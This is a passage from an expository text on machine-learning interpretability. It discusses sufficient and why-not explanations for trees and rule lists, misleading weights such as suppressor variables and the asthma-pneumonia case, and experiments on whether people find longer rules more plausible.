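A second sufficient reason is that she is a new customer, is self-employed, has a missed payment and has high credit use. Someone who blocked rule 1 with "new customer" instead of "no guarantor" would have found this reason.

The paper argues that most people couldn't find such reasons by inspection, and mistakes in its own examples support this. For another input to the original list, the paper first gives the prediction as 0 under the default rule. But the fifth rule applies and the prediction is 1, as the paper's explanation assumes a few lines later. In a different example, it gives a reason with two features, although one of them is enough in the list as printed. These may be typing errors, but specialists in the subject made them in lists of only six and seven rules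 plus a default.

The researchers also measured redundancy in rule lists from CN2, a well-known training program. They built each explanation using hand-style rules, then had software remove every condition it could. For the worst datasets, about half of the conditions in an average explanation were redundant. Part of this may come from how they built the explanations. By their description, they added a condition for every earlier rule, instead of only for earlier rules with a different outcome. With this method, the lender's list would again produce the unnecessary condition about missed payments.

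Each rule in an unordered set can be read without considering earlier ones, but two rules with opposite outcomes may apply to the same person, or no rule may apply. *No silver bullet* reports no known training method that guarantees exactly one outcome for every possible case.

### Why not approve?

A refused applicant may care less about why the lender refused her than about what would have to change for it to approve her. The researchers call this a why-not question. An answer is a set of features that could change the decision if their values changed, with no unnecessary features in the set. For the self-employed applicant, there are four:

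- She clears the missed payment.
- She lowers her credit use.
- She finds a guarantor and stops being self-employed.
- She finds a guarantor and becomes an existing customer.

A guarantor alone wouldn't help, because rule 2 would still apply. She couldn't tell this from her first sufficient reason, which has "no guarantor" as one of its three conditions and might suggest that finding a guarantor would be enough. The change has to break her second sufficient reason too. In general, the why-not answers are exactly the smallest sets of conditions that include at least one from every sufficient reason.

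For a tree, software can find all the answers quickly. It takes each path to a different decision, lists the features the applicant would have to change to follow it, and discards any list that contains a shorter one. The original applicant, with a missed payment, 60% credit use and five years in her job, has two answers. She can lower her credit use to 50% or clear the missed payment, since her five years in the job are enough for the other branch.

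For rule lists, *No silver bullet* proves that even deciding whether any change would alter the prediction is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means running the list on the changed applicant. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion possible applicants.

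The proof turns Boolean satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, into a rule list. For example, a lender might have many requirements of the form "has savings, or owns a home, or has no dependants". Each requirement becomes a rule that refuses anyone who fails all three parts, and a final rule approves everyone left. An applicant who fails the first requirement can get a different decision only if some combination of features satisfies every requirement at once. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem. This example is simplified, and the list in the paper has some extra rules.

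The paper's conclusion that interpretability is "unattainable" for why-not questions about rule lists seems too strong. NP-completeness concerns how hard the worst cases become as lists get longer, not whether a person can answer the question for four rules. A lender that has approved at least one customer also already knows that approval is possible. Finding a change with nothing unnecessary in it remains difficult, and the paper says this is computationally hard too. But in its experiments, software removed the redundant conditions from each rule-list explanation in a small fraction of a second.

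Answers to why-not questions may help people with some tasks more than others. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper about software agents that act on beliefs and goals, cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. Some participants got ordinary "why" explanations, and others got contrastive explanations, which compare what happened with an alternative. The contrastive group understood the car no better but was significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

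### Is a shorter explanation a better one?

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that decision trees "rate an A+" on interpretability. Izza and colleagues conclude that they "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability is equated with the succinctness of explanations, though they acknowledge that the term has no rigorous definition. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether brevity is the right test.

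Reasonable tests of interpretability differ in how much redundant conditions matter. Under Lipton's test of simulatability, three redundant conditions matter little, because they add only three easy steps. *No silver bullet* proposes a much harder test, which it calls comprehensibility, in which a person has to find a sufficient reason by hand, with nothing redundant in it. Most research on comprehensibility tests only whether people can apply a model correctly, and someone who can do that perfectly may still be unable to find such a reason.

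The shorter explanation also leaves out steps the program took, such as the test for an unpaid judgment, which an engineer may need to know about. A sufficient reason is quicker to read than a path, but it can take longer to check. Anyone can check a path by following it through the tree. To check that two squares are enough in the tic-tac-toe tree, a reader has to examine every path that ends in "no win". That tree has only three such paths, but a large tree might have hundreds.

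Still, a better argument for sufficient reasons than their length is that they tell the reader more about the policy. The four alarms have 16 possible combinations, and the full path covers only one of them, while "Credit use above 90%, so refuse" covers eight. From this rule, the applicant can conclude that nothing else in her record would have prevented the refusal. The full path leaves her to guess whether her lack of a bankruptcy counted against her.

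Izza and colleagues also point out that software can efficiently compute rigorous explanations for trees, which they regard as the real justification for calling trees interpretable. But the lender then has to run a separate program after training to decide which parts of the path to quote, so the explanation is partly post-hoc, though unlike LIME's it involves no approximation.

Experiments are needed to show whether people do better with the short form, but much of the case for brevity rests on more general claims. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, cites cognitive science research showing that people generally prefer short explanations, and uses it to argue for one type of explanation over another without testing either on people. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), researchers showed people two explanations of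 how software had scheduled some meetings. In one group, 41 of 64 participants said the shorter one was easier to understand, as did 51 of 63 in another. These answers are opinions and don't measure how well anyone understood the schedule. People also sometimes prefer rules with extra conditions.

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, measured how quickly and accurately people classified flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations taken from a logic program, then classified six new cases without explanations. One group got the full trace of the program's reasoning, a second got explanations without the irrelevant details, a third got explanations that clustered interchangeable details together, such as "water or mud" for a flower's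 habitat, and a fourth got both changes. Removing details significantly reduced the time people took to answer, but the significant gain in accuracy came from clustering.

This is some evidence that shorter explanations save effort, and weaker evidence that they improve understanding. Clustering may help because it gives people information about cases they haven't seen. Someone who reads "water" can't know that mud would have led to the same result. A letter that only drops redundant conditions gives no such information about the remaining conditions.

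The details that Saribatur and colleagues removed also differed slightly from redundant conditions, because they counted a detail as irrelevant if it made no difference among the cases in the study. In their example, a flower must have spiky leaves to have a scent, but they drop this condition because every flower in the set has spiky leaves. Someone who later met a flower with smooth leaves could wrongly conclude that it has a scent. A redundant condition in a tree path is safer to remove, because the prediction stays the same for every possible case that meets the remaining conditions.

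## Weights and rules that contradict what people know

An explanation can be short and easy to follow and still seem absurd to its reader. For example, a doctor might see a formula in which old age lowers a patient's risk, or a loan officer might see one in which heavy borrowing counts in an applicant's favour. In the terms used earlier, such formulas are comprehensible but not justifiable.

### A feature that only cancels noise

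Suppose one sensor on a patient's scalp picks up a brain signal mixed with heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use a case like this to show how a linear formula can mislead. The two readings are

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

A formula with weights w₁ and w₂ then gives

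w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁ × signal + (w₁ + w₂) × noise

The output equals the signal for every amount of noise only if w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, so the best weights are 1 and −1. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 5, the sensors read 7 and 5, and the formula gives 7 − 5 = 2.

The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first, although its reading contains no trace of the signal. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. The second sensor helps because the first sensor's reading is ambiguous. A reading of 7 could be a signal of 2 with noise of 5, or a signal of 6 with noise of 1, and the second sensor's reading is needed to tell which.

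Using contributions instead of weights doesn't remove the problem. If signal and noise both average zero, the contributions measured from the average are 7 and −5, so the heartbeat still looks like a major reason for the result.

The noise can also change the weights while the signal stays the same. If the heartbeat reached the first sensor three times as strongly, the best weights would be 1 and −3. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that the noise largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights, so nobody can tell from the weights alone which part of the input produced the output.

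A suppressor's weight can also be positive. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first of two channels correlates at 0.83 with the condition the researcher wants to detect, and the second at 0.04. The best linear formula reaches a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The factor of two depends partly on units. With both channels on a common scale, the second would have a little over 40% of the first one's weight, which is still a lot for a channel that is almost useless by itself.

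Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the disease depends on how far a patient is above that. The best formula is then

score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A 30-year-old with a pressure of 140 scores 25, and a 70-year-old with the same pressure scores 5. The weight on age is negative, even though the disease is equally common at every age, because it adjusts for the pressure that is normal at each age. A doctor who takes the negative weight to mean that old age protects people will reject the formula.

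Features that do have some relation to the outcome can also end up with the opposite sign from the one people expect. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a linguistics paper, gives a condition for this. With two positively related features, the weaker one's weight turns negative when

correlation between the features > (weaker one's correlation with the outcome) / (stronger one's correlation with the outcome)

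Suppose credit use has a correlation of 0.5 with default, the number of open accounts has a correlation of 0.1 with default, and the two features have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. Because 0.3 is more than 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, a linear regression will give open accounts a negative weight. People with more accounts default slightly more often overall, but slightly less often than people with the same credit use and fewer accounts. The variance inflation factor, the usual check for overlapping features, is only 1.10 here, where 1 means no overlap. The paper reports the same figure for its own case and explains that the check misses the problem because it doesn't measure how strongly each feature is related to the outcome.

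### Two copies of one feature

Weights can also have surprising signs for no good reason at all. Suppose the lender buys credit-use figures from two credit bureaus, which report 60% and 60.2% for the applicant. One formula might combine them with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and another with weights of 3 and −2:

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 60.2 = 60.1
3 × 60 − 2 × 60.2 = 59.6

For any applicant, the two results differ by 2.5 times the gap between the bureaus' figures. If the lender multiplies the result by 0.03, as in its original formula, switching formulas changes this applicant's log-odds by only 0.015. But in the second formula, high credit use at the second bureau appears to make her a safer borrower. Compared with an average of 50% at both bureaus, the second bureau's figure contributes −0.61 and the first bureau's contributes 0.90. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.30 from equal weights. The combined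 contribution is therefore fairly stable, and only its division between the two bureaus is arbitrary.

Training finds the weights that best fit the old records. When features are near-duplicates, their weights depend on tiny differences between their values, which may come only from rounding or the day of the month. A fresh sample of borrowers could easily reverse the signs of those weights.

Many training programs add a penalty for large weights, which makes the 3 and −2 formula less likely. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights strongly favours equal weights, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5 while 3² + (−2)² is 13. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights also discourages 3 and −2, but it doesn't distinguish 0.5 and 0.5 from 1 and 0. Chen and colleagues point out that Lasso, which uses this second penalty, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, while Elastic Net, which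 uses both penalties, spreads the weight among them. With Lasso, the applicant might learn that one bureau's figure mattered and the other's didn't, which, like the explanation with 3 and −2, is true of the formula but hard to believe.

Weights of 3 and −2 aren't always arbitrary, though. If A is this month's credit use and B is last month's, then 3A − 2B = A + 2(A − B), which is the current level plus twice the recent rise. The negative weight makes sense because, of two people who both use 60% of their credit now, the one who used 80% last month is paying off debt and the one who used 40% is running it up. If changes in credit use predict default, this pattern should persist in new data.

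### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of an implausible rule, from a mid-1990s project. Researchers on the project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of their programs learned readable rules from old patient records, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

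Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for people with pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that when researchers asked doctors about the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The doctors added that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. This explanation was the doctors' judgement and had not been measured, but it accounts for the pattern without implying that asthma is harmless.

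The model can predict correctly and still be dangerous. Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die under their usual care. If nearly all the asthmatic patients in the records went to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of about 5% for them and 11% for everyone else. A model trained on these records will give asthma a negative weight, which lowers the predicted risk. If a hospital uses that model to decide whom to send home, the death rate among its asthmatic patients could rise from 5% to 25%.

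The project had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate. On one dataset, the neural network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than a patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients. They assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct that. But they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, for example about pregnant women, who may also get more aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

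Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model, with a few terms for pairs of features, on the records of 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on those of another 4,352. The asthma term was still negative. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these too. Patients with no recorded result for a certain blood test also had a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

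Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the asthma term by setting it to zero or having an expert redraw it with a positive value. The right value can't be estimated from the records if hardly any asthmatic patients in them got ordinary care. Caruana thinks deleting the asthma column before training wouldn't solve the problem either, probably because related features, such as wheezing, would pick up some of the same pattern.

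Whether the original model needs repair depends on its use. An insurer forecasting how many customers will survive under current care should keep the negative weight, because it makes the forecast more accurate. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

Lending records can mislead a model in the same way. If loan officers approved people with a recent bankruptcy only when they had large savings, the bankrupt borrowers in the records are unusually safe. A model that doesn't include savings may then associate bankruptcy with lower risk.

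### Does the model use the second sensor?

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors think that suppressor variables undermine the case for linear models. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees sex in the formula may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease or even helps cause it. They write that such examples "refute" the widely accepted notion that linear models are easy to interpret.

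They propose that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By this standard, the heartbeat sensor is unimportant, and an explanation that lists it as a reason is mistaken.

One could reply that the formula does subtract the heartbeat reading, so an explanation that leaves this out misdescribes the formula. Wilming and colleagues accept that the reading influences the model. They define one set of features that influence the model's decisions (in a linear model, those with non-zero weights) and another set that are associated with the outcome. The heartbeat reading belongs only to the first set. They object when people treat the first set as if it were the second.

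The dispute is partly about what "using" a feature means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes between forcing a feature to take a value and observing that it has that value, and notes that the two can give very different answers when features are correlated. In the sensor example, forcing the second reading from 0 to 5 while the first stays at 7 lowers the output by 5. But someone who only observes that the second reading is 5 rather than 0 should expect no change in the output, because the first reading will also be 5 higher on average, which cancels the effect.

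The observation-based method for sharing credit, which Chen and colleagues recommend for discovering causes, still gives the suppressor nonzero credit. Suppose signal and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Someone who learns only that the first reading is 7 should expect a signal of 3.5. Learning next that the second reading is 5 lowers this to 2, a change of −1.5. If they learn the second reading first, it doesn't change the expected signal. Averaging the two orders gives the first sensor 2.75 and the second −0.75, compared with 7 and −5 when the calculation forces values.

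A similar distinction, between changing a patient's recorded age and the patient growing older, matters for the blood-pressure formula. If a clerk changes the age on the form from 50 to 70 and nothing else, the score falls by 10. If the patient actually ages 20 years and his blood pressure rises by the average amount for those years, his score stays the same.

This matters most for features such as sex and race. Suppose a hiring test gives women scores that are 5 points too low for reasons unrelated to the job. A model that adds 5 points for women has a weight on sex, and removing that weight would bring the unfairness back. Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that a weight on such a feature therefore doesn't show whether the model exploits the feature or removes its influence. To find out which, a regulator would have to check how the test scores relate to job performance.

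The 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues describes two users who need different answers. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain produce a function, and she might remove the wrong tissue if she relied on the weights. An engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs the most accurate reading possible, and so needs the heartbeat sensor. The engineer would be right to object to a description of the device that omitted that sensor.

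For the surgeon, they convert the weights into a "pattern", which measures how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output. In the sensor example, the first reading rises and falls with the output x₁ − x₂, but the second doesn't, so its entry in the pattern is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this method to more complex models. It measures each feature against the model's output instead of the true outcome, because otherwise the result would explain the task and not the model. But nobody could calculate the prediction from the pattern. A patient told only that his blood pressure mattered couldn't work out why a younger man with the same pressure got a higher score.

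Post-hoc methods have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what many such methods would report for a two-feature example of this kind. Most of them, including LIME and Shapley values, give the suppressor some importance, as do tests that delete a feature and measure how much worse the predictions get. These tests correctly show that the model needs the heartbeat reading, since without it the formula would give 7 instead of 2.

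*cc-Shapley* (2026) objects to the proposed definition because features can carry information together that none of them carries alone. Suppose a hall light is on when its two switches are in different positions and off otherwise, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so the definition treats neither switch as important, even though together they determine the answer.

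The definition also wouldn't have flagged the asthma rule, because asthma is statistically associated with survival in the records. Both copies of a duplicated feature meet the definition too, including the one whose weight has the wrong sign. These cases don't contradict Wilming and colleagues, who call their definition preliminary and offer the association only as a necessary condition, but they show that the definition catches just one of the ways a weight can mislead.

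"Interpreting" a model can mean learning how a feature is related to the outcome or learning what the model computes. Suppressor variables refute the idea that anyone can read the first from a weight, but not Rudin's narrower claim that an interpretable model's explanations are faithful to what the model computes.

### What a surprised reader can conclude

A weight may seem unbelievable because the model is wrong, because the reader has misread the weight, or because the reader holds a mistaken belief about patients or borrowers.

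Misreading is the easiest source of conflict to check. A weight describes how the model's prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same, while people's beliefs are often about the feature by itself. For example, older people can have more of a disease overall but less of it than younger people with the same blood pressure. Fitting a second model with only the surprising feature shows whether this difference explains the conflict. Retraining on a new sample, or on random subsets of the old one, shows whether the weight is stable.

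The table gives the usual results.

| Reason for the surprise | After retraining on a fresh sample | When the feature is alone in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate features | The weight swings widely and may change sign | It has the expected sign |
| Suppressor variable | The weight stays about the same | It is near zero |
| Past decisions shaped the records | The weight stays about the same | It is still surprising |
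| The reader's belief is wrong | The weight stays about the same | It is still surprising |

The last two rows are identical, so these checks can't distinguish between them. In the pneumonia records, people with asthma did die less often, and data on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it. To find out whether asthma protects people, someone had to know how the hospitals treated patients with asthma.

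Sometimes nobody knows why a model has learned a pattern. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, predicted risk rises steeply with age until about 85 and then levels off, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that treatment may work equally well for the very old, that other illnesses may kill them first, or that the model may have failed to learn a real increase. The curve also jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or might be an accident of the data. Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human, social or policy effects, which is a reason to consider hospital practice before biology.

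Haufe and colleagues noted in 2026 that an expert may also reject a correct explanation, because a model may rely on complex patterns that people don't yet know about.

### An accurate model with a faithful explanation

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation doesn't necessarily describe how the world works, however faithful it is to the model and however well the model predicts. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows how the world produced the outcome.

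In the first example, neural networks detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. They relied partly on the small markers that show which side of the body is which, because the X-rays of infected and healthy people came from different sources. Explanation methods correctly revealed this reliance. At new hospitals, where the markers were no longer linked to infection, the networks lost about half their performance.

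Testing at other hospitals can't expose every such error. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A model that uses posture and a model that uses the lungs will then make the same predictions everywhere. They would disagree about a sick patient who lies like a healthy one, but no such patient turns up naturally. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward where everyone lies the same way. Both require knowledge of X-rays or hospitals that neither model contains.

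Testing the rule about asthma in the pneumonia project would have required data on asthmatic patients treated at home. Deliberately treating them at home would have put them at risk, and Caruana and colleagues note that it usually isn't ethical to vary care to collect better data. The project had to rely on the doctors' knowledge of asthma instead.

Even a model that is right about every possible case may work differently from the world. The two loan trees discussed earlier make identical decisions but test missed payments and credit use in opposite orders. If one tree's decisions were always correct, the other's would be too, and each explanation would accurately record its tree's steps. But at most one of them could match the order in which things happen in the world, if there is such an order.

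Oh and Jin wrote about post-hoc explanations of opaque models, but their argument applies at least as well to a linear formula. Reading the weights gives an exactly faithful explanation, and they argue that even exact faithfulness leaves this gap open. A lender can't close it by forbidding a negative weight before training either, because the positive sign would then be the lender's assumption rather than something it learned from the records.

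They do accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis, as long as people can check it against theory or new evidence. The asthma rule, for example, was a poor guide to treatment, but it was useful because it led the researchers to ask the doctors what had happened to those patients.

### Disbelief as a warning sign

An implausible weight is therefore a good reason to investigate a model before rejecting it. Wilming and colleagues point out that an explanation that disagrees with an expert's knowledge may undermine trust in a model that performs optimally. A hospital that dropped age from the blood-pressure formula because the negative weight looked wrong would get worse predictions, with most of the error falling on the youngest and oldest patients.

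People who rely on disbelief to find errors will also miss the ones that look sensible. Caruana and colleagues' model gives cancer patients a higher risk of dying from pneumonia, and the researchers immediately offer several reasons for this. They are probably right, but a weight that was too high because of a quirk in the records would have looked just as reasonable. People also can't react to a pattern they never see. The rule-learning program of the 1990s produced no rule about chest pain, so the original team didn't discover that problem until the newer model displayed it.

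People with access to the records and some knowledge of how they were produced are best placed to follow up a warning. A refused applicant who reads that high credit use at one bureau counted in her favour can't retrain the lender's model or look up its old loans. But she can ask the lender to explain that line, and the lender can check fairly easily whether the sign stays the same when the model is retrained.

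## Which explanations people accept

Doctors wouldn't have acted on the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, even though the rule is very short. Yet researchers often assume that people prefer the shortest correct explanation. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for example, measures how many of a method's explanations use only a few concepts, on the intuition that analysts find shorter ones more accessible. It cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with at most eight concepts. That is evidence about how well people use explanations, but Fürnkranz and colleagues suspect that acceptance works differently. They argue that, other things being equal, longer explanations may be more convincing.

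### Recognising an elephant and describing one

A discriminative rule separates a class from everything else. For example, "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from all other animals. A characteristic rule runs in the opposite direction and describes the class, such as "if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk." The other features are redundant for recognising elephants, but someone who has never seen one learns very little from the trunk alone.

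Programs that learn rules usually produce discriminative ones, because they favour conditions that quickly exclude cases from other classes. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the usual scoring formula with an "inverted" one that gives more weight to keeping the cases a rule is meant to cover. They ran both on records of 8,124 mushrooms. The usual formula's first rule is that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. The inverted formula's first rule is that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule matches 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the second matches 2,192, and neither matches any edible ones.

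The data give almost no reason to choose between these rules, but Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer ones look more convincing because the short ones often rest on a single property. The next short rule is that buff-coloured gills mean poison, which covers another 1,152 mushrooms without a mistake. Someone deciding what to eat might still doubt that gill colour alone is enough to go on. A rule based on a foul smell is just as short but probably more satisfying, since people already avoid food that smells bad. A rule can therefore seem inadequate because of the property it uses, as well as because it uses only one.

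The longer mushroom rules still predict the class from the properties, so they only resemble characteristic rules. Another way to get a fuller description is to keep the short rule and list beside it other properties that differ between the classes. Gamberger and Lavrač tried this in medicine, and their experts found the rules more plausible with the additions.

### Paying people to compare rules

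Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the effect of rule length with the paired comparisons described earlier, in which crowdworkers chose the more plausible of two rules. The rules predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, the quality of life in a city, the number of traffic deaths in a country, or how well critics rate a film. Each pair had a longer and a shorter rule that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom is edible, one from four properties of the gills, stalk, ring and spores, and the other from odour alone.

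The workers lived in the United States, Britain and Canada and earned seven cents per judgment. To qualify, they had to pass a quiz that included pairs of rules differing only in the order of their conditions, for which they should have had no preference. The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs.

Each judgment gave the researchers two numbers: how many more conditions rule 1 had than rule 2, and how strongly the person preferred rule 1, from −2 to +2. They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares every judgment with every other. Two judgments agree if the one with the larger length difference also has the stronger preference for rule 1, and disagree if it has the weaker one. Without ties,

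tau = (agreeing comparisons − disagreeing comparisons) / all comparisons

Tau is 1 if every comparison agrees, −1 if every comparison disagrees, and about 0 if length and preference are unrelated. A tau of 0.37 would mean that a little over two-thirds of the comparisons agree. A five-level scale produces many ties, which the full formula adjusts for.

| Topic | Rule pairs | Judgments | Tau | Tau after a check on "and" |
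|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | – |

People preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and had no clear preference for longer or shorter rules about traffic or films. They didn't prefer shorter rules on any topic, which counts against the assumption that people accept shorter rules more readily.

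The evidence that people actually prefer longer rules is weaker. The largest effect comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treats each judgment as independent even though the same people judged several pairs. The pairs also don't isolate length. The two "edible" rules above have no condition in common, so people who chose the longer one may have liked its particular conditions rather than how many it had. Comparing a rule with the same rule plus extra conditions would be a better test.

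### Linda and the word "and"

In a well-known psychology experiment, people preferred the longer of two statements. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) recounts that 85% of people chose the feminist bank teller. That answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

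One explanation is that people misunderstand the question. "He invited friends and colleagues" can mean that some guests were friends and others were colleagues, and people might read the "and" between a rule's conditions the same way. If so, they would think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer longer rules because they misread "and". They repeated the mushroom and city comparisons with added quiz questions, which required people to notice that one rule's conditions could never all be true together. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. The researchers conclude that misreading "and" accounts for part of the preference.

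The quiz also changed who took part. The failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second group may have contained more careful people. A rough calculation suggests that the drop in tau for cities is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the drop for mushrooms.

*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) argues that the Linda answer is not a fallacy, because people are judging how well each answer fits the description, which statisticians call its likelihood. Suppose there are 1,000 bank tellers, of whom 100 are feminists, and that Linda's description fits 20 of the feminists and 9 of the others. It then fits 20% of feminist bank tellers but only 2.9% of all bank tellers, so the feminist answer has the higher likelihood. However, a person who fits the description is still more likely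 to be a bank teller (29 people) than a feminist bank teller (20 people).

A bigger problem with the comparison is that an extra condition makes a rule claim less, whereas "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" claims more than "Linda is a bank teller". If all mushrooms with buff gills are poisonous, then all mushrooms with buff gills and a white veil are poisonous too. The longer rule is therefore at least as likely to be true, and someone who prefers it for that reason has made no mistake. The conjunction fallacy can explain the results only if people misjudge how many cases a rule covers, or if they judge rules by how typical the conditions sound, as many seem to do with Linda.

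### 995 films or 55

In the first two experiments, people didn't know how accurate the rules were. A third experiment used the film pairs again but showed people how often each rule was right. One rule was that English-language films get bad ratings, which was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another was that English-language films released in 2010 get bad ratings, which was right for 29 of 55, or 53%.

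The 53% is much less certain. If the films were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 49% to 55% for the shorter rule and about 40% to 66% for the longer one. The figure based on 995 films therefore deserves more weight.

People responded to a rule's percentage accuracy but not to the number of films. The correlation (tau) between accuracy and plausibility was 0.00 when people couldn't see the figures and 0.24 when they could. Showing the figures probably caused this difference, since nothing else in the procedure changed. For the number of films, tau was −0.07 without the figures and −0.08 with them, and neither was significant. Psychologists call this failure to consider the number of cases insensitivity to sample size.

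This could lead people to favour long rules. Longer rules tend to fit the training data more closely but match fewer cases, so their accuracy is more often due to luck. Suppose half the borrowers in a group default. A rule that matches three of these borrowers will look 100% accurate one time in eight, and a program that tries thousands of rules will find many such rules. A loan officer who looks only at the percentage would choose one of them over a rule that is right for 900 borrowers out of 1,000.

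### Relevant conditions and familiar names

People may also like long rules because these rules are more likely to contain something that sounds relevant. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other workers rate how relevant each property or condition was to the outcome, then compared the ratings with the earlier preferences. For rules about cities, people tended to prefer those whose conditions had higher ratings, with a tau of 0.29 for a rule's average rating and 0.31 for its highest.

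For mushrooms, the highest rating had a tau of 0.27, but the average had a tau of −0.11. Rule length could produce this pattern, because a rule with five conditions is more likely to include one that people consider important, but also more likely to include unimportant ones that lower the average. The experiment can't show whether people liked the long mushroom rules because of their best condition or because of their length. For traffic, there was no relationship. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the conditions were regions of the world, which correlate with accidents but don't cause them.

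If one plausible condition can get people to accept a rule, it can also get them to accept a rule that contains a bad condition. The lender with the bug that favours odd-numbered days might get more people to accept "the application arrived on an even day and the applicant has missed a payment" than the date alone, even if the missed payment didn't affect the decision. Extra conditions don't always make a rule more convincing, though. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Martire and colleagues in which weak evidence of guilt made people less inclined to think the accused was guilty.

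Familiarity might matter too. When asked whether Hong Kong or Chongqing is larger, many people choose Hong Kong because they have heard of it, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. Longer rules are more likely to include a name that people recognise. To test this idea, the researchers estimated how well known each condition was using PageRank, which scores a Wikipedia article by the links leading to it. PageRank had no significant relationship with plausibility for cities, traffic or films. But links between articles may be a poor measure of what a crowdworker recognises, so the idea is still largely untested.

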